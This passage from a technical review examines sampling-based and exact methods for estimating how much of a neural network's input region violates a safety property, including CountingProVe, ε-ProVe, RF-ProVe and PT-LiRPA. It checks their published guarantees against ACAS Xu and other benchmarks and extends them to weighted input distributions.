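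In the main experiments, β is 0.02 and t is 350. The probability that a single run is too high could be as much as 98.6%, but the probability that all 350 are too high is at most 2^−7, or 0.78%.

The published proof has a gap. It assumes that a violating input survives s cuts with probability 2^−s, but the pseudocode does not fix s in advance, so the number of cuts can depend on the coin tosses. In the running example, a run that keeps the left half of the square can stop after one cut, because that half contains no violating inputs. A run that makes a second cut must have kept the right half, so a violating input survives those two cuts with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4.

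The result still holds. Each violating input starts with a weight of 1, which doubles when the input survives a cut and becomes 0 when it is removed. The average weight stays at 1 after every cut, even if some runs stop early, as long as the decision to stop depends only on what has already happened and the number of cuts is limited.

The guarantee does not require the bound to be close to p, so an algorithm that always returned 0 would satisfy it. Because the bound can be far from p, Marzari and colleagues can argue that CountingProVe runs in polynomial time, under some conditions on the time limit, sample size and cuts, even though counting is #P-complete.

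### The upper bound and the two-sided confidence

To get an upper bound on the violation rate, CountingProVe runs again on the safe inputs and subtracts the result from one. In the running example, the safe inputs fill 11/16 of the square and their median cut is at x1 = 11/32. With perfect cuts and β at 0.02, the lower bound on the safe rate is 67.8%, so the violation rate has an upper bound of 32.2%. Its lower bound is 30.8%.

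Marzari and colleagues state that both bounds are correct together with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt), which would be 99.2% with their settings, but that guarantee applies to each bound separately. Each bound can fail with probability up to 0.78%, so the chance that at least one fails may be as high as 1.56%. The interval therefore has a guaranteed confidence of 98.4%, slightly less than the "at least 99%" in the paper's tables. Making the two sets of runs independent would not help noticeably. Raising t from 350 to 383 would restore 99% but would require about 9% more computation.

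The correction matters more at lower confidence levels. In a test with β = 0.02 and t = 137, each bound has 85% confidence, which guarantees only 70% confidence for the interval.

The parameter β also limits how narrow the interval can be. The smallest of several estimates is, on average, no larger than a single estimate, so the average lower bound is at most 2^−β · p. For the same reason, the average upper bound is at least 1 − 2^−β · (1 − p). Subtracting one from the other gives

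average width ≥ 1 − 2^−β

This limit is the same for every network and violation rate. At β = 0.02, it is 1.38 percentage points, and even perfect median cuts cannot improve on it.

### Results on small networks

Marzari and colleagues first tested CountingProVe on seven small networks of the kind described earlier. The exact counter had finished on only three of them, the ones with two inputs.

| Inputs | Exact violation rate | CountingProVe interval | Time |
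|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.78% | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min |
| 2 | 55.22% | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 min |
| 2 | 68.05% | 66.21% to 69.1% | 45 min |
| 5 | unknown | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 min |
| 5 | unknown | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 min |
| 5 | unknown | 91.73% to 96.23% | 121 min |
| 10 | unknown | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |

All three intervals that can be checked contain the exact rate. The paper gives the width of the last interval as 3.98 points, but its endpoints are 2.98 points apart.

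The exact counter has little left to count in these runs. On a two-input network, 17 cuts that each halve the violating volume leave about one part in 131,000 of it, and the researchers used 45 cuts on the larger networks. BaB, the verifier that timed out on a full five-input network, could therefore serve as the counter inside CountingProVe and produce an interval in about three hours. With the same random seed, BaB and ProVe gave identical intervals, as two exact counters should.

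SampleCount had used between one and seven runs with a safety factor of at least two. That is acceptable for a count with over a thousand digits, but not for a violation rate. The next table shows the effect of different choices on the two-input network with a rate of 55.22%, at the paper's 99% level:

| β | Runs (t) | Interval | Width (points) | Limit set by β | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 54.13% to 57.5% | 3.37 | 1.38 | 34 min |
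| 0.1 | 70 | 51.36% to 59.17% | 7.81 | 6.70 | 8 min |
| 1.5 | 5 | 19.39% to 84.35% | 64.96 | 64.64 | 32 s |

β accounts for almost the entire width in the last two rows, but errors in the medians contribute more than β does in the first row. Lowering the confidence saves time but does not narrow the interval. At 85% per bound, the width was 3.48 points and the calculation took 14 minutes.

Better medians require more samples. The researchers varied m on the same network, keeping β at 0.02 and t at 350. The last column shows the width of a 99% interval from a single plain sample of the same size:

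| Samples per median (m) | CountingProVe width | Time | Plain sampling width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 13.8 | 13 min | 0.36 |
| 1 million | 5.74 | 24 min | 0.26 |
| 1.5 million | 3.37 | 34 min | 0.21 |
| 3 million | 3.21 | 40 min | 0.15 |
| 5 million | 2.24 | 60 min | 0.11 |

### Results on ACAS Xu

For φ2, Marzari and colleagues report intervals for 34 ACAS Xu networks, with an average width of 2.83 points and an average time of 242 minutes. They point out that the runs are independent, so running them in parallel would take less time.

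The upper bounds are much weaker than the lower bounds. When the violation rate is low, the factor 2^−β reduces the lower bound only slightly, but it adds about 1.4 points to the upper bound because almost the whole region is safe. For example, property φ3 holds on most of the 45 networks, including all five for which the paper reports results. After more than three and a half hours on each of these five, the lower bound was 0% and the upper bound was between 2.26% and 2.88%. Plain sampling could rule out rates of 2.26% or more at 99% confidence with 202 random inputs, if none of them violated the property.

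The φ2 table is meant to include only networks that violate the property, but one of its 34 networks, network 3.3, does not. The same appendix reports that α,β-CROWN returned UNSAT for it in 74 seconds. CountingProVe's interval of 0% to 2.54% is correct, but it doesn't show whether the network has no violations or a few.

Marzari and colleagues later compared CountingProVe's lower bounds with exact rates from ProVe_SLR. The bound was 1.32% against an exact rate of 1.43% for network 4.3, 1.96% against 2.2% for network 5.8, and 0.093% against 0.15% for network 4.9. Violations were rarest in network 4.9, where the bound missed more than a third of the violating volume. On four robot navigation networks with rates above 20%, it missed only about 4% to 6%. Using ProVe_SLR as the exact counter reduced the time for an ACAS Xu lower bound from just over two hours to less than one, because CountingProVe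 needed fewer cuts before the exact count.

### Comparison with plain sampling

In their paper on safe regions, Marzari and colleagues also estimated φ2 rates from a million random inputs per network. For network 2.1, 99.25% of the inputs were safe, so the estimated violation rate was 0.75%. This estimate took 0.6 seconds, while CountingProVe took 246 minutes to place the same rate between 0.45% and 5.01%.

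| Network | CountingProVe interval | Million random inputs | Exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.45% to 5.01% | 0.75% | unknown |
| 2.7 | 2.35% to 5.22% | 2.65% | unknown |
| 4.3 | 1.3% to 3.61% | 1.44% | 1.43% |
| 4.9 | 0.10% to 2.61% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 5.8 | 1.96% to 4.65% | 2.26% | 2.2% |

At 99% confidence, the sampling error for network 2.1 is about ±0.02 points. CountingProVe took about 25,000 times as long and produced an interval roughly a hundred times wider. CountingProVe ran on a desktop with a graphics card and sampling ran on an Apple M2 machine, but the difference in hardware cannot explain such a large gap in running time.

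CountingProVe also relies on sampling. On ACAS Xu, it used 3 million samples for each median. With 45 cuts and 350 runs, that is about 47 billion samples for the lower bound and as many again for the upper one. The samples for the first cut come from the whole region, so the share that violate the property is already an estimate of the violation rate. For network 2.1, the error of this estimate would be about 0.013 percentage points at 99% confidence. The algorithm uses the samples only to place the cut and discards the estimate, though it is more accurate than the algorithm's own result.

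Both methods give bounds that are only probably sound, so the extra time does not produce a stronger kind of guarantee. Branch and bound can give bounds that are certain to hold. On three ACAS Xu networks, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* reports that such lower and upper bounds were less than 0.7 points apart within an hour.

### The case for CountingProVe

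In the ProVe_SLR paper, Marzari and colleagues accept that sampling is orders of magnitude faster than their approach, but argue that it can miss very small violation rates, which may matter when lives or expensive equipment are at risk. When they tested a small network with three inputs, a million random samples contained no violations, while ProVe_SLR found a violation rate of 0.00012%.

This is a good argument for exact counting, but not for CountingProVe. At that rate, a million random inputs contain 1.2 violations on average, and about 30% of samples that size contain none. A sample with no violations correctly implies, at 99% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.00046%, as it is here. CountingProVe also draws random inputs to find its medians, and a batch of 1.5 million would contain about two violations. We could not expect its upper bound to fall below 1.38%, which is about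 3,000 times the limit from plain sampling.

Corsi and colleagues, who include two of CountingProVe's inventors, found that in practice the method gives poor estimates when the violation rate is around 1% or less. They used it for a first assessment of robot controllers and rechecked every result below 1% with ProVe or the verifier Marabou.

The method has one advantage over plain sampling, in that its lower bound remains valid however biased the sample of violating inputs is. SampleCount depends on this. One formula in its experiments has nearly 9,000 variables, and its solutions are so small a fraction of all assignments that uniform draws would never find one. A local search program found solutions, with no guarantee that it sampled them uniformly, and SampleCount used them to compute a lower bound of 5.9 × 10^1339 in about half an hour. Two exact counters had found no solutions after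 12 hours.

When a neural network's violations are very rare, the algorithm could similarly use an adversarial attack, which searches for violating inputs by following the network's gradients, instead of drawing inputs at random. If the attack found inputs throughout the violating set, the cuts would be well balanced and the lower bound could be close to the true rate, even at one in a billion, without the billions of draws that plain sampling would need. If the attack missed large parts of the set, the bound would still be valid but might be close to zero. The upper bound would not improve, because it depends on the safe inputs. The published experiments do not test this, since CountingProVe draws its samples uniformly.

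## Accepting cells on the strength of samples: ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe

Plain sampling measures how much of a region violates a property but doesn't show where the violations are. Exact splitting does, but it takes hours on ACAS Xu. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe combine the two by dividing the region into boxes, as a verifier would, and judging each box by running the network on random inputs from it.

### From a count to a list of boxes

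Marzari and colleagues named the underlying task AllDNN-Verification in their paper on safe regions. The network and property are the same as in the counting problem, but the goal is to find the safe set, or the violating set, instead of its size. Anyone who has the whole set can measure it, so the task is at least as hard as counting. It is also the same task as computing an exact preimage.

Since a finite list of boxes can't exactly fill a set with slanted sides, the paper aims for an approximation. The boxes must lie inside the safe set, not overlap, and be at least ε wide along every input, and they should leave out as little of the set as possible. ε-ProVe relaxes the requirement that the boxes lie inside the safe set, so the boxes it returns as safe can contain some violating inputs.

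### Wilks's tolerance limits

The earlier rule for samples without violations also applies to a single cell. If n random inputs from the cell are all safe, a developer can say with confidence 1 − R^n that at least a fraction R of the cell is safe.

ε-ProVe uses a more general result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. Let q be the output value that exactly a fraction R of the cell exceeds. The smallest output in the sample is above q only if all n draws are, which has probability R^n. Otherwise, at least a fraction R of the cell gives outputs no lower than the sample minimum. The argument works for any continuous distribution of outputs, so it requires no knowledge of the network.

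To apply it, ε-ProVe adds an output that is zero or more for safe inputs and negative for violating ones. For the running example, this would be 1/2 − y. ε-ProVe treats the cell as safe if the smallest sampled value is at least zero, and as violating if the largest is negative.

### The algorithm and its sample size

ε-ProVe starts with the whole region and repeats these steps:

1. Draw n random inputs from a cell and run the network on them.
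2. If all n are safe, add the cell to the safe list. If all n violate the property, add it to the violating list.
3. If the sample is mixed, cut the cell in two and test each part with fresh inputs.
4. If a mixed cell has reached the size limit, leave it off both lists.

The confidence has to cover all the boxes together. For m independent tests, the chance that none of them goes wrong is at least (1 − R^n)^m. Setting this equal to the desired total confidence α gives

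n = ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R

With R at 99.5%, α at 99.9% and 10,000 cells, this comes to 3,216 samples per cell. Marzari and colleagues give 3,250 as sufficient and use 3,500 in their experiments. Doubling the number of cells adds only 138 samples per cell.

The choice of cuts matters much more. The researchers compared five rules and preferred one that picks the input and position that best separate the safe samples from the violating ones. For φ2 on ACAS Xu network 2.1, this rule gave 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. Picking the input at random gave more than 22,000 in over four minutes.

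### Results

The table shows some of the results, with reference rates from an exact count for the two-input networks and from a million random inputs for the others:

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share in safe boxes | Reference safe rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network 1 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Small network 2 | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% | 0.3 s |
| Small network 3 | 2 | 252 | 31.07% | 31.72% | 0.3 s |
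| Navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |
| Navigation 3 | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% | 75.5 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1, φ2 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 s |
| ACAS Xu 4.9, φ2 | 5 | 601 | 99.62% | 99.85% | 4.3 s |

The exact safe rates for the small networks are 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points lower than those implied by the original counting paper, which reports the same running times for what appear to be the same networks. This difference is smaller than the amount ε-ProVe leaves out.

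In the navigation runs, the researchers allowed at most 18 cuts between the full region and any final box, so each box spans the full range of at least four of the 22 inputs. The method still covered about 95% of the safe volume, which suggests that some inputs have little effect on whether the network's output is safe.

For ACAS Xu network 3.3 and one other navigation network, ε-ProVe returned the entire region as a single safe box in 0.4 seconds. The verifier VeriNet confirmed that both properties hold everywhere, which the samples alone could not have established.

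The result for network 2.1 is a poor measurement of the violation rate. The safe boxes leave out 2.53% of the region, more than three times the 0.75% violation rate that plain sampling estimated in under a second. The extra time is worthwhile only if the developer needs the boxes.

### What a safe box can contain

With R at 99.5%, up to 0.5% of each safe box can violate the property without breaking the guarantee. For network 2.1, the safe boxes could contain violations that fill up to 0.49% of the region, or about two thirds of the estimated total. The guaranteed lower bound on the safe rate is 96.98% (99.5% of 97.47%), not the full 97.47%.

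The guarantee is weaker still for networks with fewer violations. Network 4.9 has an estimated violation rate of 0.15%, but its safe boxes could contain violations filling 0.498% of the region. The guarantee would therefore hold even if all of the network's violating inputs lay in boxes marked safe. The same is true of networks 2.9, 3.4 and 4.1.

In the running example, ε-ProVe can accept a cell that contains violations. Suppose the first cut falls at x1 = 0.51. The cell to the left contains two violating triangles, at (0.51, 0) and (0.51, 1), which together fill about 0.02% of it. A decision verifier would return SAT, but 3,500 random inputs miss both triangles about half the time. When they do, ε-ProVe accepts the cell, and its guarantee is still correct because 0.02% is below 0.5%.

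The researchers tested the guarantee by running the exact counter ProVe on all 252 safe boxes from the third small network. Only two boxes contained violations, which filled 0.031% of one and 0.0488% of the other. The paper compares these figures with a limit of 0.05%, but the limit for R = 99.5% is 0.5%, so the boxes passed by a wider margin than the paper claims. Both boxes are also tiny, and their violations fill only about five billionths of the whole region.

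We would expect violating shares of this size. A box in which 0.05% of inputs violate the property has about a 17% chance of passing 3,500 draws, compared with about one in 40 million for a box at the 0.5% limit. The violating share in an accepted box will usually be far below the limit, but this check covers only one two-input network. To guarantee a limit of 0.05%, ε-ProVe would need about ten times as many samples per cell.

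### Which cells the confidence must cover

The published theorem sets m to the number of boxes in the longer of the two returned lists. This is too low, because every cell that ε-ProVe tests has a chance of passing by luck, including those it rejects and splits. Suppose every cell tested were 99.4% safe. Very few would pass, but every box on the safe list would break the 99.5% guarantee. The chance that the list contains such a box grows with the number of tests, even if the list stays short.

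The correction requires little extra work. A tree of cells 18 cuts deep contains at most 524,287 cells, and setting m to that number raises n to about 4,010. With the 3,500 samples used, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one cell is at most 1.3%, so the confidence for the safe list is at least 98.7% instead of 99.9%.

The published settings may be sufficient for network 2.1. If every cut halved its cell, the 2.53% of the region outside the safe boxes could contain at most 6,632 cells of the smallest size. With the 2,462 safe boxes included, the whole tree would need at most 18,187 tests, and 3,500 samples are enough for about 41,600 tests. But the preferred cutting rule doesn't halve cells, so this calculation is only a guide.

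### The coverage theorem

The same theorem promises that the safe boxes cover most of the safe set. If the safe set divides into boxes at least kε wide, with k at least 3, ε-ProVe is supposed to recover a share of at least

((k − 2)/k)^d

where d is the number of inputs. The formula allows for losing a strip of width ε at each end of each side.

The theorem also requires R to be greater than 1 − ε^d, so the smallest cell must fill more than 1 − R of the region. This prevents ε-ProVe from labelling a large cell that contains a small safe pocket as violating. The experiments don't meet this condition. Eighteen halvings produce cells that fill 2^−18 of the region, or about 0.0004%, while 1 − R is 0.5%, roughly 1,300 times as much. With R at 99.5%, the condition allows only seven halvings. Eighteen would require a higher R, and therefore about 4.2 million samples per cell for 10,000 cells.

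In practice, the method loses very little of the safe set by breaking the condition, because by Wilks's result at most 0.5% of each box on the violating list is safe. A corrected theorem could subtract this loss from the promised coverage.

More seriously, the guarantee is weak even when the condition holds. With five inputs and 18 halvings, cells are on average about one twelfth as wide as the region, so k can't exceed 12 and the guaranteed coverage is at most 40%. With 22 inputs, the cells are too wide for the theorem to apply. The theorem also assumes that boxes can exactly fill the safe set, which is impossible when the boundary is slanted. The high coverage in the experiments is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the theorem.

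### RF-ProVe: boxes from many trees

ε-ProVe builds one tree of cuts, which can break a simple region into thousands of boxes. In their paper on preimage bounds, Marzari and colleagues introduced RF-ProVe to produce shorter lists. It adapts the random forest, a machine learning method that trains many decision trees on random variations of the same data. A decision tree makes a series of cuts, each on one input, so each of its final pieces, called leaves, is a box.

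RF-ProVe works on a target set, which can contain either the safe or the violating inputs:

1. Draw 20,000 random inputs from the region and label each as inside or outside the target set.
2. Train a collection of trees on random resamples of these inputs, with at most five cuts on the way to any leaf.
3. Collect the leaves whose training inputs are all in the target set.
4. Accept a leaf at once if it contains at least n training inputs. Otherwise, draw n fresh inputs from it and accept it only if all of them are in the target set.
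5. Remove duplicates and boxes that lie inside others, then use fresh random inputs to estimate how much of the target set the list covers. Stop when coverage reaches the chosen level.

Unlike the trees in an ordinary random forest, these don't vote. Boxes from different trees can overlap, so a few large boxes can cover an area that a single tree would have to divide into many pieces.

The researchers compared RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and PREMAP, a tool whose boxes provably lie inside the target set. They used the VCAS aircraft networks and three control tasks. In the table, "error" means the share of the returned volume that lies outside the target set:

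| Task | Method | Boxes | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
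| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The goal was 90% coverage for VCAS and Dubins Rejoin and 75% for Cartpole and Lunar Lander. RF-ProVe was the only method to reach the goal on Dubins Rejoin, where ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. RF-ProVe also had the shortest list on three tasks and tied with PREMAP on VCAS. However, ε-ProVe was faster on Cartpole and Lunar Lander, and only PREMAP's boxes are certain to contain no errors.

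### Testing RF-ProVe's guarantees

RF-ProVe draws n = ln δ / ln R samples from each box, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With δ at 0.1% and R at 99.5%, this gives 1,379 samples. But the 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. As with ε-ProVe, confidence in the whole list has to account for every candidate tested. The paper considers forests with up to 32,000 candidate boxes, and 99.9% confidence in a list drawn from that many would require about 3,450 samples per box.

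Accepting a leaf because it already contains enough training inputs is harder to justify. Wilks's result assumes that the box is fixed before the sample is drawn, but the tree places its cuts to keep unwanted training inputs out of the leaf, so the training inputs can't serve as an independent test. In the paper's experiment, skipping the filtering step and accepting every apparently pure leaf raised the error rate from 0.3% to more than 3.4% on both Lunar Lander and Dubins Rejoin. Many of those leaves contained few training inputs, so the problem should be milder for leaves with 1,379 or more, but drawing fresh inputs for every box would remove it.

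The purity guarantee can fail when boxes overlap. The paper claims that if each box is at least 99.5% pure, so is their union, but its proof adds up the volumes of the boxes as if they were disjoint. For example, ten boxes could each contain the same five-dimensional cube, which lies entirely in the target set, and extend slightly beyond a different one of its ten faces, so that 0.5% of each box is outside the target set. The impure parts don't overlap, so all ten add to the union while the cube counts only once, making the union about 4.8% impure. The measured errors are much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

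The coverage theorem needs far more training data than RF-ProVe uses. It requires every cube of width 1/32 to receive at least n training inputs on average. For a network with two input dimensions, that would take more than 1.4 million training inputs instead of 20,000, and each additional dimension multiplies the requirement by 32. The reported coverage is estimated by testing 10,000 random inputs, which is a sound method, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the result.

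### Linear relaxations with sampled ranges

Sampling can also be used in the calculation within each cell. The linear relaxations in ProVe_SLR rely on limits, l and u, that are guaranteed to contain every possible sum entering a ReLU unit. PT-LiRPA, from Marzari and colleagues' 2025 paper on tightened relaxations, instead runs random inputs through the network and uses the smallest and largest sums it observes as l and u.

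These limits are no longer certain, because the true range can extend beyond them, and every later step relies on them. In the cell that illustrated ProVe_SLR, with x1 from 0.8 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.4, the second unit's sum z ranges from −0.2 to 0.4. If the samples reach only from −0.19 to 0.39, the upper line becomes 0.39/0.58 · (z + 0.19). At the corner (1, 0.4), this line gives about 0.397, slightly below the unit's true output of 0.4. But if no sampled input switches a unit on, PT-LiRPA treats the unit as off throughout the cell and misses any violation the unit causes.

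A SAT answer that comes with a counterexample doesn't depend on these limits, because a developer can run the network on that input. An UNSAT answer does depend on them, as would the labelling of a cell as safe or violating if a counter used these relaxations.

Under the weaker of the paper's two guarantees, the resulting bounds hold on at least a fraction R of the region, with a chosen confidence. If the bounds show no violations, the developer learns that at least a fraction R is safe, which plain sampling could establish directly. For 99% confidence that 99.9% of the region is safe, PT-LiRPA's formula would require about 3.1 million runs per unit on a network with 300 units, while plain sampling would require 4,603 runs in total. PT-LiRPA also uses Wilks's formula for one limit, although it needs both a lower and an upper limit. To capture 99% of the sums between the sample's minimum and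 maximum with 99% confidence, a developer needs 662 samples, not the 459 given by the one-limit formula.

The stronger guarantee covers the whole region. It extends the sampled limits by a margin based on extreme value theory, which uses the most extreme observations to estimate how far the true extreme might lie beyond them. If Y1 and Y2 are the two smallest sums observed, the lower limit becomes

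Y1 − (Y2 − Y1) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1)

where p is the permitted chance of failure and a describes how quickly sums become rare near the minimum. This holds only if the sums follow the assumed pattern near their extremes, and then only approximately for a finite sample. The exponent also appears to be wrong. The distribution that the paper assumes gives −1/a, not −a, which makes the published margin too narrow when a is above 1. If a sum reaches its minimum at a corner of a five-input cell and changes with all five inputs, a is 5, and a limit meant to hold 99% of the time would hold only about 78% of the time.

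The chance of failure also adds up across units. For m units with two limits each, the paper's total confidence is 1 − 2mp. One experiment uses p = 1% on networks with at least 1,024 units, which makes the total confidence negative, so there is no guarantee for the network as a whole. Reducing p enough to restore 99% confidence would make the margins at least 2,000 times wider.

Despite these problems, the method performed well on benchmarks. The verifier α,β-CROWN had left eight of 96 image-classification properties unresolved. Adding PT-LiRPA let it report all eight as safe and cut the total time by more than two thirds. But no exact method confirmed those eight answers, so the benchmark doesn't show that they are correct.

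### Using samples only to choose the boxes

A tool can keep much of the speed of sampling without giving up certainty. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, fit a tree to sampled inputs, concentrating on those whose outputs are close to the safety threshold. The tree produces boxes that follow the boundary, and the verifier CROWN then tries to prove each box entirely safe or entirely violating. If CROWN can't, the tool samples that box again and divides it further. A bad sample can place the cuts poorly and make the tool run longer, but it can't make a bound false. The researchers report that the tool runs up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound.

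Developers can also add proofs after sampling. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) passes each apparently safe region to a formal verifier such as Marabou and relabels it as unsafe if the verifier finds a violation. In the running example, the verifier would find the violation in the cell that ends at x1 = 0.51. Unless the developer split that cell again, all of it would then count as unsafe, even though 99.98% of it is safe.

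## From a share of inputs to a probability of violation

The methods described so far give every part of the input region equal weight, although in use some inputs occur constantly and others never do. In their paper on tightened relaxations, Marzari and colleagues criticise exact verifiers for treating an isolated, improbable violation in the same way as a large unsafe area. A violation rate measures the size of the violating set but does not reflect how likely those inputs are. To account for likelihood, a developer has to choose a distribution for the inputs and replace volume with probability.

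### Weighting the violating set

If the inputs have density p(x), the violation probability is the integral of that density over the violating set Γ:

violation probability = ∫_Γ p(x) dx

When the density is the same everywhere in the region, this equals the violation rate by volume.

In the running example, let x2 be uniform and independent of x1. The share of x2 values that violate the property is then 0 when x1 is at most 1/2, 2·x1 − 1 when x1 is between 1/2 and 3/4, and 1 when x1 is above 3/4. If x1 has density 2·x1, which makes large values more common, the violation probability is

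∫ from 1/2 to 3/4 of 2t(2t − 1) dt + ∫ from 3/4 to 1 of 2t dt = 1/12 + 7/16 = 25/48

or 52.1%. With the opposite density, 2(1 − x1), it is 5/48, or 10.4%. If x1 always stayed below 1/2, there would be no violations, and if it always stayed above 3/4, every input would violate the property. The violation rate is 31.25% throughout, because the network and the violating set don't change.

### Applying a violation rate to other distributions

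A developer who knows only the violation rate can still put a limit on the violation probability. If the density is nowhere more than c times the uniform density, the violating set can have at most c times the probability it has under uniform inputs:

violation probability ≤ c × violation rate

| Distribution of x1 | Violation probability | c | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 31.25% | 1 | 31.25% |
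| Density 2·x1 | 52.1% | 2 | 62.5% |
| Density 2(1 − x1) | 10.4% | 2 | 62.5% |
| Uniform below 1/2 | 0% | 2 | 62.5% |
| Uniform above 3/4 | 100% | 4 | none (125%) |

The limit is often loose because it allows for the worst case, in which the density is highest on the violating inputs. A map of the violating set can tighten it, since c needs to bound the density only on that set. In the example with density 2(1 − x1), every violating input has x1 above 1/2, where the density is below 1. The developer can therefore set c to 1, which lowers the limit to 31.25%.

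The bound becomes useless when real inputs fill too small a part of the region. If they fill a share s of its volume, their average density there is 1/s times the uniform density, so c is at least 1/s. If each input variable is uniform over half of its range, c is 32 for five variables, about a million for 20, and a 237-digit number for the 784 pixels of a small image. ACAS Xu network 4.9, which has five input variables, violates φ2 on 0.15% of the region, so with c at 32 the violation probability is at most 4.8%. If each variable covered only 27% of its range, c would be about 700 and the bound would exceed 100%.

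Bounding the violation probability through the violation rate can take far more samples than estimating it directly. With 20 inputs that each cover half of their range, showing that the probability is below 0.1% would require showing that the rate is below about one in a billion. At 99% confidence, that takes about 4.8 billion runs on uniformly sampled inputs without a violation. If the developer can sample from the real input distribution instead, 4,603 runs without a violation are enough.

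No finite c exists when the inputs obey an exact relation, because they then lie on a surface with no volume. For example, the violation rate was zero in the earlier case where the property required y < 1, but if x1 were always 1 in practice, every input would violate it.

### Reweighting boxes

Methods that split the region into boxes need only the probability of each box in place of its volume. For independent inputs, this is a simple product:

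P(box) = (F1(b1) − F1(a1)) × … × (Fd(bd) − Fd(ad))

Here input i runs from ai to bi within the box, and Fi(t) is the probability that the input is at most t.

After 23 verifier calls, the exact splitting algorithm had proved 5/8 of the running example safe and 1/4 violating, with two mixed squares left over. The same cells give bounds for any distribution:

| Density of x1 | Proved violating | Undecided | Bounds | True value |
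|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 12.5% | 25% to 37.5% | 31.25% |
| 2·x1 | 43.75% | 15.6% | 43.75% to 59.4% | 52.1% |
| 2(1 − x1) | 6.25% | 9.4% | 6.25% to 15.6% | 10.4% |

None of these rows needs another verifier call. To narrow the bounds further, however, the tool should split the undecided cells with the highest probability, which may not be the largest. PV, the branch-and-bound tool from Boetius and colleagues, chooses cells this way, and Li and colleagues also use probability to decide which parts of the region to refine.

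PV can handle many distributions with dependent inputs. Box probabilities have closed forms for many mixture models and for many Bayesian networks, which describe the distribution of each variable given the values of a few others. They have no closed form for correlated Gaussian inputs, but a developer can write such inputs as z = A·x + μ, where the entries of x are independent standard Gaussians. PV treats this linear function as an extra first layer of the network and splits the space of x.

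Gaussian inputs also have no upper or lower limit. PV first splits an unlimited input at 0, then splits the positive side at 1, 2, 4 and so on. For a standard Gaussian, only about 0.003% of the probability lies above 4, so the cell that extends to infinity soon contains too little probability to matter.

An extra first layer can also handle inputs that lie on a thin surface. Suppose x1 and x2 in the running example are always equal, and their shared value t is uniform between 0 and 1. A layer that copies t into both inputs turns the network into y = ReLU(2t − 1), which violates the property when t is above 3/4, so the violation probability is 25%. The tool then has only one input to split. A generative model made of ReLU units could also serve as the extra layers, but the combined network would be larger and harder to bound.

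Boetius and colleagues note that PV doesn't account for floating-point errors in the probabilities it computes. These errors could matter when a developer wants to certify a very small probability.

### Integrating over polytopes

Exact counting by activation pattern also works for probabilities, but it now requires an integral over each polytope. In the running example, three patterns contain violations. With density 2·x1, the two violating triangles each have probability 3/32 and the trapezium has probability 1/3, which again adds up to 25/48. The integrals over the triangles are easy because the integral of a linear density over a triangle is the triangle's area times the density at its centroid.

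Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, propose a general framework for such calculations. They describe the network and the property as a logical formula whose conditions are linear inequalities or true-or-false variables. Each consistent way of making these conditions true or false, written μ, picks out a polytope. The weighted model integral of a formula Δ adds up the integrals of a weight function w over all these polytopes:

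WMI(Δ, w) = Σ over μ of ∫_μ w(x) dx

If the weight is the input density, the probability of a violation, given that the input is in the region, is the integral over the violating inputs in the region divided by the integral over the whole region. The same framework covers decision trees and combinations of different models. It can also compute the probability that two models give different answers.

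Most exact solvers for these integrals use piecewise polynomial weights, which can approximate any density as closely as needed. A solver can use Gaussian weights if it integrates by random sampling, but the result is then only a statistical estimate. The obstacles to larger problems are the same as in exact counting, and Morettin and colleagues consider scaling beyond very simple models an open challenge.

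*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) reduces the number of pieces by fixing a unit as on or off only when necessary. It handles the other units with linear relaxations of the network's output and of the sum entering each fixed unit. The pessimistic side of each relaxation gives a lower bound on the probability that the output is acceptable and the fixed units are in their chosen states, and the optimistic side gives an upper bound. The tool then splits the piece with the widest gap between the two bounds. Wang and Tsiotras report that it consistently outperforms earlier tools on problems with a medium or large number of inputs, where splitting the input space into boxes works badly.

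Wang and Tsiotras also say these probabilities are easy to compute for Gaussian inputs, because a linear function of Gaussian inputs is itself Gaussian. This gives a simple formula for a single inequality. But a piece with ten fixed units requires 11 inequalities to hold at once, and computing that probability generally requires numerical integration. For other distributions, they suggest integrating the density or using Monte Carlo sampling, though sampling would make the bounds only statistical.

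### Sampling from the chosen distribution

Plain sampling needs only independent draws from the distribution, so it works even when the density has no known formula. The Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson formulas apply unchanged. ε-ProVe must also be able to draw from the distribution restricted to each box. Its purity guarantee then refers to probability inside the box rather than volume.

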